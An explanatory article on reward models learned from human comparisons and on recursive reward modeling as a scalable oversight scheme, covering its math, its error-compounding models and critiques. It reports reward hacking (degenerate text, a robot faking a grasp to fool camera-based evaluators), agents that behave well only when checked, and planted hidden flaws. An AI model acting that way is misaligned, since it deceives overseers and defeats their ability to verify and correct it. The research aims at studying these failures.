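# Learned reward models on a single task, and recursive oversight built on them

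## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of work, such as a summary or a chat answer, a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer it. Developers train it on human judgments because, for many tasks, most people can recognize a good result but nobody can write down what makes it good. They then train a second model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant.

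The question is whether a network can learn what people want on one task well enough for developers to optimize against it and then build on it. Recursive reward modeling, proposed in 2018, would use agents trained with such networks to help people judge the next, more capable agent, so any fault in the method on tasks people can judge unaided would be present from the first stage.

### The training loop

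*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks. Labelers watched two short clips of a game or a simulated robot and picked the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described it as three steps that a team can repeat.

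To collect comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of each Reddit post in their dataset from several sources (the current policy, the model it started from, and the post's author) and paid people to pick the better of two. They then fitted a reward model to those choices and trained the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores more highly. Labelers can then compare new summaries from the improved policy, and the process repeats.

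Asking labelers to choose between outputs avoids most of the problems with asking them for scores. When Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, careful labelers used the scale differently, scores drifted as the policy changed and people adjusted to its new output, and when most scores were 7 or 8, careless workers could pass the quality checks with simple tricks. Labelers can also produce many comparisons at once by ranking several outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They had each labeler rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through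 the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training update prevented this overfitting.

Repeating the loop is the expensive part, and teams do it less than diagrams of the method suggest. On Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers 71% of the time preferred a policy trained with fresh comparisons throughout to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. But they also blamed the hurried pace of continuous collection for poor labels, and Stiennon and colleagues switched to large, slower batches. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of outputs from models that had not yet been through the third step. Much of the time, the reward model is therefore scoring a kind of output for which it has little human data.

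### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and makes the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depend on the difference alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give an even split. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points gives the odds of winning. In both systems only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Developers usually fix a zero point afterwards. Stiennon and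 colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

To build the network, developers usually take a language model and add one small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They train it by lowering this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. A reward model that gave both outputs the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. If 73 labelers in 100 chose A, the average loss would be lowest with a gap of about 1 between the scores, so the size of the gap depends on how much labelers disagree. But in Ziegler and colleagues' data, only 5% of the questions went to more than one labeler. For the rest, the network is trained on a single choice, so it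 has to estimate the odds from similar pairs.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair. But it wrongly assumes that people's mistakes vanish as the gap between two scores grows. A tired labeler will sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits, because all three gaps would have to be positive, and gaps around a circle always add up to zero.

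Developers have tried many changes to this recipe. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the loss for how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen answer, then dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped little at larger scale. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a language model replaces people in labeling preferences, and others in which it writes out a verdict instead of giving only a score. Lambert judges that none of the changes to the loss has become standard practice.

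### Training against the score

In the third step, the policy writes an output, the reward model scores the finished text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more likely. If nothing else constrains the policy, its writing quickly deteriorates. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from novels in a cheerful tone, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labels and no other constraint. The policy produced continuations such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored as very positive.

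The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away from the model that the policy started from. The policy is trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the output, π(y|x) the probability that the policy writes y, π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β a number that the developers choose. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, that answer loses 2.3β from its reward. The average of the log term over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, which serves throughout this literature as the measure of how far a policy has moved.

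Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. In the novel-continuation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked their labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

The effect of β can be calculated exactly, because the best possible policy under this objective writes each output with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β). If the starting model is equally likely to write two answers with scores of 2 and 1, the best policy at β = 1 writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second, a 73–27 split that is also the predicted split among labelers. At β = 0.1, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often, so an answer that about a quarter of people would have preferred almost never appears. The same would happen if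 the one-point gap were a scoring error.

The penalty keeps text fluent but has no bearing on whether it is good. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Training still kept the policy close to natural language, but now pushed it toward the lowest human ratings. The researchers had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in good English, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

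Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from the starting model and keep the one that scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimization, much as a smaller β does, and researchers like the method for experiments because it is simple. To compare it with trained policies, they have long used a formula for its KL divergence from the starting model, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one nearly every time, and the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to exact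 when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long texts.

### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a reward model reliable may mean that it predicts human choices, that its ranking of outputs stays accurate when a policy trains against it, or that the human choices match what people would want on reflection. A reward model can be reliable in any one of these senses but not in another.

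Prediction is easy to measure. Researchers set some comparisons aside and count how often the reward model picks the same output as the person did, which is called held-out accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new labelers and 72.4% on those used in training, so most of what the reward model had learned applied beyond the labelers it was trained on.

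Holding up under optimization is a much harder requirement, and held-out accuracy barely measures it. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly except that it gives a top score to one bad output in every hundred. Such an output appears in about 2% of random pairs, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most two points. But in best-of-n sampling with n = 100, at least one overrated output is among the samples 63% of the time, and when it is, it wins. Optimization magnifies errors at the top of the score range that have little effect on an average over ordinary pairs. Stiennon and colleagues saw real quality fall in this way when they optimized a policy hard enough, an effect known as overoptimization.

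Experiments on the reward model alone cannot show whether the labelers' choices are worth learning, because the held-out labels come from the same people working under the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that good ratings from the labelers who had trained their system showed that it fitted those labelers, but not that the ratings captured what anyone really cared about. Their summarizer had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and they suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Labelers may also be judging something slightly different from what matters. The InstructGPT labelers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person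 could choose differently on the same pair at each stage while following instructions. Lambert adds that preferences shift over time and with the way a comparison is framed, which is a problem for a method that collects a label once and trains on it later.

### How much accuracy noisy labels allow

Held-out accuracies in the seventies fall short of 100% partly because of the labels, and a simple calculation shows how much of the shortfall might be due to them.

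Suppose that one output in every pair really is better, and that each labeler independently picks it 85% of the time. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A reward model that always picked the better output would match a single label only 85% of the time. If a reward model picks the better output with probability q, it matches a label with probability 0.85q + 0.15(1 − q). A held-out accuracy of 75% would then give q = 0.857, so the model would pick the better output slightly more often than a labeler does.

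A reward model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is about as good a judge as one of them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with labelers whose comparisons they had trained on. If both figures describe the same sort of pairs, labelers and reward models were each right on roughly five pairs in six.

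This result depends on generous assumptions, including that every pair is equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and labelers always get them right, while on the other half they are right 70% of the time. Labelers are still right 85% of the time on average. A reward model that gets the obvious pairs right and guesses at random on the rest will match 75% of labels, as before, but it will pick the better output only 75% of the time rather than 86%. It has no skill on close calls, and once a policy has stopped making obvious mistakes, nearly all the pairs the reward model has to judge will be close calls.

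The assumption that errors are independent is even weaker. Suppose labelers never disagree, but on 15% of pairs they all choose the worse summary because it is longer. A reward model trained on their choices can learn this preference for length and match every held-out label while picking the worse summary 15% of the time. Taking the majority of five labels per pair would remove most independent errors but none of these shared ones, and a policy trained on the reward model's scores will learn to write long summaries.

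## The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling

Learning from comparisons works only if people can tell which of two outputs is better, and for many tasks they cannot. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave machine code, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem as examples of things that an unaided person can hardly evaluate. The team, most of them at DeepMind, proposed keeping the training loop but having people use agents they had already trained on easier tasks to help judge the results of harder ones.

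### Agents that help people judge other agents

The procedure starts with a task that the user can judge alone. A reward model learns from the user's judgments, and an agent called A₁ learns to score well under that model. The user then moves to a harder task and trains A₂, but consults A₁ before giving each verdict. In general, Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate Aₖ, for example by looking up background information, summarizing large amounts of material, interpreting Aₖ's internal workings, or solving a smaller problem that the user has split off. The user still gives the verdict, and the reward model for Aₖ learns from these assisted verdicts.

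The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To compare two drafts properly, a labeler would have to read both in full, which is far too slow for a method that needs thousands of comparisons. A helper could summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text than a novel, and most educated people could do it. Leike and colleagues would also use reward modeling to train the helper on these jobs.

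The recursion saves labor only if judging the help is easier than judging the original output, which may not hold in the novel example. Checking whether a plot summary is accurate requires having read the book, so training the helper could be as slow as judging novels directly. To avoid this, the user has to split the summary task again, for instance into summaries of single chapters, as researchers later did in experiments on whole books.

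Leike and colleagues compared the scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports, and the user teaches employees their jobs and managers how to evaluate at every level. As the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on automated help, which Leike and colleagues regarded as a gain in leverage. At higher levels, more of what the user knows about an output also comes through other agents.

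Recursive reward modeling belongs to a wider family of methods called iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano had developed. In these methods, a person working with a model produces better answers or judgments than the person could alone, and training then transfers the combined ability to a new model. In the best-known version, the new model imitates the assisted person's answers. In recursive reward modeling, the assisted person only evaluates, so the new agent can find solutions that neither the person nor the assisting model would have thought of.

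### The two assumptions

Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. They reasoned that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the difference between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. They also gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists whenever some acceptable behavior does. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if everything it has done so far is acceptable, and gives no reward otherwise. They acknowledged that the proof does not show that such a function can be learned in practice. A network still has to learn it from a manageable number of labels, and the function has to be accurate for behavior that the labels never covered.

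"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" does not specify how accurate a reward model must be. No single threshold would be enough, because the accuracy needed rises with how strongly people intend to optimize for the model's score.

The proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This would let users train agents to do things the users cannot do themselves, just as someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognize one. It would also make each step of the recursion easier than the last. If helping to judge a novel is easier than writing one, and judging that help is easier still, the chain eventually reaches a task that a person can judge alone.

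Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anybody can answer "yes" to a hard yes-or-no question, but checking that answer may require solving the whole problem. Leike and colleagues replied that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. This works well for a mathematical proof, where the user can check whether each line follows. It is less reassuring for a business plan, where the user may be unable to tell a correct explanation from a persuasive one.

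Leike and colleagues presented a set of research questions and warned readers not to mistake it for a plan that would achieve alignment. They considered only one agent serving one user, and left aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

### Proposals, objections and omissions

An analogy with logic shows what the extra levels are supposed to add. In ordinary reward modeling the agent proposes a behavior x and the user checks whether it is acceptable, written φ(x). Training the agent is like searching for an x that makes this statement true:

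∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ(x) holds"

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP, and most believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly. Leike and colleagues took this as support for the view that checking is often easier than solving.

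Now let A₂ propose a plan x and let A₁ answer with the most serious weakness y that it can find. The user checks whether y really is a weakness and then decides whether the plan survives it. A good plan has to survive every possible objection, so the statement becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y"

Each further level adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀. Nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about can be written this way with finitely many quantifiers, which suggested to Leike and colleagues that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes ideal players, and a real A₁ finds only some of the weaknesses that ∀ covers. If A₁ has learned to raise objections that sound serious to users, the plan has passed a much weaker test than the formula describes.

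The assisted evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warned that if the user leaves out one aspect of the result, the new agent may optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose the helpers for the novel-writing task check plot, grammar, characters and style, but none checks whether passages come from existing books. Copying good prose then raises the style score without any penalty. This can happen even if the agent has no preference for plagiarism, because training makes any unscored aspect worse whenever doing so raises the score even slightly.

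The 2018 proposal also suggests using recursion to decide how to divide up the evaluation. One agent would propose a division, and another would look for aspects it leaves out. Users could also judge a division by its consequences, for example by whether readers complain after publication. Consequences are better evidence when they arrive in time, because they can reveal a missing aspect that no agent thought of.

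### The argument by induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of every natural number by proving it for 1 (the base case) and then proving that if it is true of k, it is also true of k + 1 (the inductive step). Leike and colleagues argued that people could come to trust a hierarchy of agents in a similar way if reward modeling produces aligned agents, meaning agents that behave as the user intends, and if the errors that build up from level to level stay within a bound. They called this accumulation of errors an important open question.

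In this argument A₁ is the base case, because the user trains it on unaided judgment. But the argument holds only if reward modeling yields aligned agents at every level, since developers would train A₂, A₃ and their successors by the same method. If reward models reward padding on tasks that people can judge alone, they will probably do so on assisted tasks as well. A weakness on single tasks can therefore appear in A₁ and again at each later level.

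Ordinary induction also deals with statements that are exactly true, but an agent can only be aligned to some degree. If each agent is slightly worse than the one before, every step may look acceptable and the tenth agent may still be unfit for use. Unless the bound on errors rules this out, the induction fails even with a good base case.

By 2018, reward modeling had worked in simple grid worlds, simulated robots and several Atari games. But Leike and colleagues reproduced a result in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model got more reward from the model while its game score collapsed. They described agents' ability to exploit flaws in the reward model as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Their first remedy was to keep collecting human feedback during training, so that people can see new exploits and correct them. They also listed ways to stop errors from growing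 across levels of recursion, including groups of agents that check one another and agents trained to look for mistakes.

### How a failure in the base case travels

If later levels don't correct the errors they receive, small failure rates compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a hierarchy has ten steps, that each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and that one failure ruins the result. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

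In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) multiplied modeled success rates in this way for chains of overseers. For a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated success rates from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games. The highest estimate was for a game that a judge could win half the time by guessing.

Multiplication makes every failure final, which is too harsh if people can repair mistakes further up. A gentler model follows the share of wrong verdicts, e(k), from one level to the next:

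e(k+1) = a · e(k) + b

The number a says how strongly mistakes at one level cause mistakes at the next, and b is the share of new mistakes that each level adds. If the user catches half of the helper's mistakes and the rest pass through unchanged, a is 0.5. If each of the helper's mistakes leads to more than one mistake in the next agent, a is above 1. With b at 2%, the error develops as follows, where step 0 is A₁:

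| Step | a = 0.5, start 5% | a = 0.5, start 30% | a = 1.2, start 5% | a = 1.2, start 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 17.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 21.1% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 43.7% | 25.8% |

When a is 0.5, the error settles at b / (1 − a), which is 4%, even if the first agent gets 30% of its verdicts wrong. When a is 1.2, an initial error of 5% passes 20% at the fourth step, and starting with a perfect agent only delays this until the seventh. In this model, a determines whether the hierarchy is stable, and the quality of the base case determines how long an unstable hierarchy lasts.

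Nobody has measured *a* for a real hierarchy of this kind, and it would probably vary. Users lower it when they notice a bad summary or an objection that makes no sense. Optimization raises it, sometimes by a lot. In the earlier example of best-of-*n* sampling with *n* = 100, a single round of selection turned a 1% error in the evaluator into a 63% error in the chosen outputs, equivalent to *a* = 63. Users also do a smaller share of the evaluation at each successive level, so they have fewer chances to catch mistakes as the tasks become harder to check.

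### Independent and shared errors

Having several evaluators vote can reduce a. If five evaluators each err on 10% of outputs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if they all err on the same 10%, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than a single evaluator.

Most real groups of evaluators would fall in between. Suppose that each of the five is still wrong 10% of the time, but that all five misjudge the same 5% of outputs and make their other errors independently. The majority is then wrong 5.1% of the time. Adding more evaluators of the same kind could not bring this below 5%, because voting cannot remove errors that all of them share.

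The evaluators in recursive reward modeling are likely to share some errors. They may have learned from the same labelers, who prefer long summaries or trust a confident tone. They may also be nearly the same network, since Leike and colleagues noted that the agents in a hierarchy could share parameters or even be copies of one agent. Sharing saves money and helps each agent train on the kind of material it will see in use, but it also makes the agents more likely to miss the same things. This weakens the groups of checkers that Leike and colleagues hoped would dampen errors.

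A reader commenting on Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*, argued that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, and that this source of correction would disappear if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research. Subtle errors of judgment could then affect code, plots and conclusions.

Christiano had already worked on the problem of growing errors in 2016, when he pointed out that combining many decisions makes an agent more capable but less reliable. If an agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time and a task needs ten good ones, the task fails almost 10% of the time. If a larger task needs ten such tasks, it fails 63% of the time. To counter this, he proposed what he called reliability amplification, in which three copies of the agent discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote on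 which proposal they approve of. If one copy has gone wrong and the other two can recognize this, its proposal loses. The group then fails only when at least two copies fail together, which happens about 0.03% of the time if each fails independently 1% of the time.

Alternating the two operations produces a threshold in the starting failure rate. Assume that the good copies always recognize a bad one, and that each level first combines three copies by vote and then chains ten of the resulting decisions. An agent that starts with a 1% failure rate falls to 0.3% after one level and to 0.03% after two. An agent that starts at 5% rises to 7% and then to 13%. The threshold is near 3.5%. Unlike in the a = 0.5 case, the quality of the base case now determines whether reliability improves or worsens with each level. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why it matters to measure how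 reliable reward models are on single tasks before relying on redundancy.

Christiano listed conditions that make the scheme harder than ordinary redundancy in computing. Several answers may be good, and copies that chose different ones have to agree on one. If 99 answers are good, one is bad, and agents with good answers cannot recognize one another, voting cannot bring the error below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could mislead them. Voting also helps only where failures are rare. If each copy fails 60% of the time on some kind of question, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. If all the copies have the same blind spot, voting does not correct it.

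Training with a reward offers some protection that Christiano thought direct imitation lacks. If an overseer gives a wrong verdict at random 1% of the time, the average reward for any action barely changes, so an agent that maximizes the average should still avoid very bad actions. But if the errors are not random and always fall on outputs with a particular feature, the average reward for those outputs is wrong, and the agent can learn to produce them.

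A failure in the base case is therefore fatal if later levels inherit it and nothing independent corrects it, but it can shrink if fresh human evidence enters at each level. In the novel-writing example, people could read a random sample of complete novels and compare their verdicts with the assisted ones. If 10% of the assisted verdicts were wrong, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If 1% were wrong, there would still be a 37% chance that the sample included none. The sample should come from the newest agent's output, because training may have made a once-rare fault common.

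More human labels do not always provide new evidence. If the original labelers preferred long summaries because they were in a hurry, hurried labelers at the next level will probably repeat the mistake. A useful check must be prone to different errors. It could come from readers with much more time, subject experts, or results that anyone can observe.

### Leike's later case for the method

Four years later, Leike was working on alignment at OpenAI and had become more confident. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) wrote that learning from human feedback had worked better than he expected, first on games and then on language models. He said about 50,000 comparisons were enough to change InstructGPT's behavior a great deal. Early results with model-written critiques had also persuaded him that helping people evaluate was easier than he had thought.

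Leike had also argued that recursive reward modeling did not have to scale indefinitely, only far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. These systems would need no internet access, no persistent memory and little ability to pursue their own goals, and people could discard any work they could not evaluate. In the error model, errors grow less in a shorter hierarchy when a is above 1. But Leike noted that research from these systems would shape the next generation of AI, so people would have to check it unusually closely.

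He argued mainly that evaluation is easier than production, and he drew examples from well outside computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His most relevant example was scientific reviewing. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

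Much of the 77% agreement would occur by chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. The higher observed rate shows that reviewers respond to something real in the papers, but it does not show that the committees were right, since reviewers from the same field may share the same tastes.

Leike gave counterexamples of his own. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is forged, and buyers of nutritional supplements usually cannot tell whether a bottle contains what is listed on the label. He also warned that the relative difficulty of producing and evaluating an output may change when the output is designed to deceive. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of the technique would approve the code.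 Such cases are even harder to review when suspicious code may be unsafe to run.

He considered another kind of failure, in which a system is right but cannot explain why. It might predict what a new drug does in the body without being able to give reasons that a person can follow. Even with a helper of similar ability, people could not tell whether the drug is safe, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. For code, he proposed rejecting any program that depends on a claim without evidence, even if the claim is true. People would lose some correct and useful work under this rule, and it would protect them only if they or their helpers noticed that the evidence was missing.

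Leike's most important safeguard is that people should evaluate each kind of assistance separately before using it to evaluate the larger task, so that every verdict rests on a series of human judgments. He would keep checking systems this way after release, because developers who simply rely on a model to generalize correctly can't tell when it stops doing so. These checks provide the fresh evidence that keeps *a* below 1, provided that people can still judge each piece correctly.

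### Objections from outer and inner alignment

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed a version of recursive reward modeling separately for outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would be happy with a model that truly pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues that objective rather than something else that happened to earn a high score during training.

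To assess outer alignment, Hubinger imagined training continued to its theoretical limit and unrolled the process into a tree. At each point, a person consults a model, and reward modeling uses that person's assisted judgments to train a new model, which the person at the next point consults. If the models were instead trained to imitate assisted people, the equivalent tree would contain only people consulting one another, and one could at least ask whether careful people would give good answers. In recursive reward modeling, every level also contains a model optimized to score as highly as possible. Hubinger found it hard to say what such a tree would do and called its alignment a very open question.

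This difficulty also applies to the base case, ordinary reward modeling. His answer to the outer question there depended on how good the human feedback is, whether the system can recognize unfamiliar situations, and how easily the agent can fool the user into thinking it is doing a good job. Researchers can study all of these on single tasks. A bad result would count against every level of the tree, although good results would not prove that the whole tree is safe.

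Inner alignment is harder to fit into the error model. A helper might behave well when it is likely to be checked and differently when it is not. Its measured error would then be low even if its real error were high, and sampling its ordinary work would not reveal the difference. A vote among its copies would not help if they behaved the same way. Hubinger therefore studied a version in which the assisted user also searches for deceptive or catastrophic behavior in the model, and training penalizes what the user finds. Leike and colleagues had made feedback on an agent's internal workings optional.

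Hubinger thought that reward modeling could make deception harder to rule out because it trains agents to plan. One way to rule out deception might be to verify that a model is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for its current step and not for later effects of its output. Recursive reward modeling is attractive partly because its agents can learn strategies that work over many steps, but such agents would fail that check. A weaker check, that the model optimizes for nothing beyond the current episode, might still be possible but would probably be harder. If even that check failed, models in different parts of the tree could each act to steer the final result. Hubinger also allowed that reward modeling might make deception easier to find, by producing better helpers than imitation does.

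Leike replied to the inner-alignment objection by reducing it to the outer-alignment problem. If developers have a reward function they can trust in a new situation, they can see the model go wrong there and retrain it. This is reasonable for mistakes that show up quickly and do limited harm, but it depends on the reward model staying accurate in unfamiliar situations, which the base case has to establish. Leike added that the reward model has to keep up with changes the agent causes, and that high-stakes settings also need a way to prevent the first serious mistake.

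Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a broader complaint about Christiano's amplification scheme in an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought that replies to one of his objections made others worse, and he saw no single set of choices under which the whole scheme would work. Recursive reward modeling faces at least one conflict of this kind. Small steps between levels make each agent easier to judge but add more places for errors to enter. Large steps shorten the chain, but the user's helper may then be too weak for the job.

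By late 2025, much of this disagreement was about what people could learn from existing models. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned, but pointed out that people could still read their work and judge whether it was good. The hard form of the outer problem begins when no one can do that. He thought the inner problem had already appeared, but only in easy forms, in which models wrote down their misaligned reasoning where people could see it. His preferred remedies included oversight methods that can scale without correct answers from people, and tools for examining models' internals.

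Leike, writing from Anthropic in January 2026, was more optimistic than he had ever been, because simple changes to training had removed several kinds of bad behavior. But he agreed that nobody had solved the case where people no longer understand what a system is doing. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to extend assisted oversight to hard tasks without clear right answers, and had made little progress. Their best guess was that the tasks for which they had human labels do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so they could not check the method on the tasks where it would help.

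## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017–2018

By 2018, reward modeling had worked on Atari games and simulated robots. These tasks are far simpler than judging a novel, but they come with a programmed score. Researchers can train an agent on human comparisons alone, without showing it the score, and then use the score to measure how well it did.

### Comparing clips of a second or two

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from seven Atari games and eight simulated robots. Contractors could pick the better clip, call the two tied, or answer that they couldn't tell. Before comparing Atari clips, they played the game for five minutes. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not read its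 goal from it.

The reward model scored each moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum over its moments. The team trained an ensemble of three such networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. They asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the three networks' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

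On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed almost as well as agents trained directly on the programmed reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated labels, which come from a program that always picks the clip with more programmed reward. The exception was a walking robot called Ant, for which human labels did better, apparently because contractors were told to favor clips in which it stood upright.

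Results on Atari were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They eventually came close on Seaquest and Q*bert, but never did on Space Invaders or Breakout. The team also collected 5,500 human labels per game, which usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it earns few points to learn from, but the labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

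Each human-labeled result came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little. But the experiments showed that a deep network could learn a usable goal from feedback on less than 1% of an agent's experience. The labor was also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

The researchers also taught behaviors that had no programmed reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip. Other agents learned to run on one leg and to keep level with the other cars in Enduro. These demonstrations are closer to the method's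 intended use than the games are, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and had no score to check the results against.

### Endless rallies and a false grasp

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the reward model then sometimes captured only part of the game, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

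*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that an agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that no labeler has seen. If the model overestimates the reward for a situation, the agent learns to seek that situation out. Early labels are especially inadequate for Pong, presumably because clips of an agent that still plays badly contain many missed balls and few winning shots.

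In its usual procedure, the team avoided this by asking for comparisons throughout training. On Atari, it also trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old comparisons did not outweigh new ones.

OpenAI described another failure in its post. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved. More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

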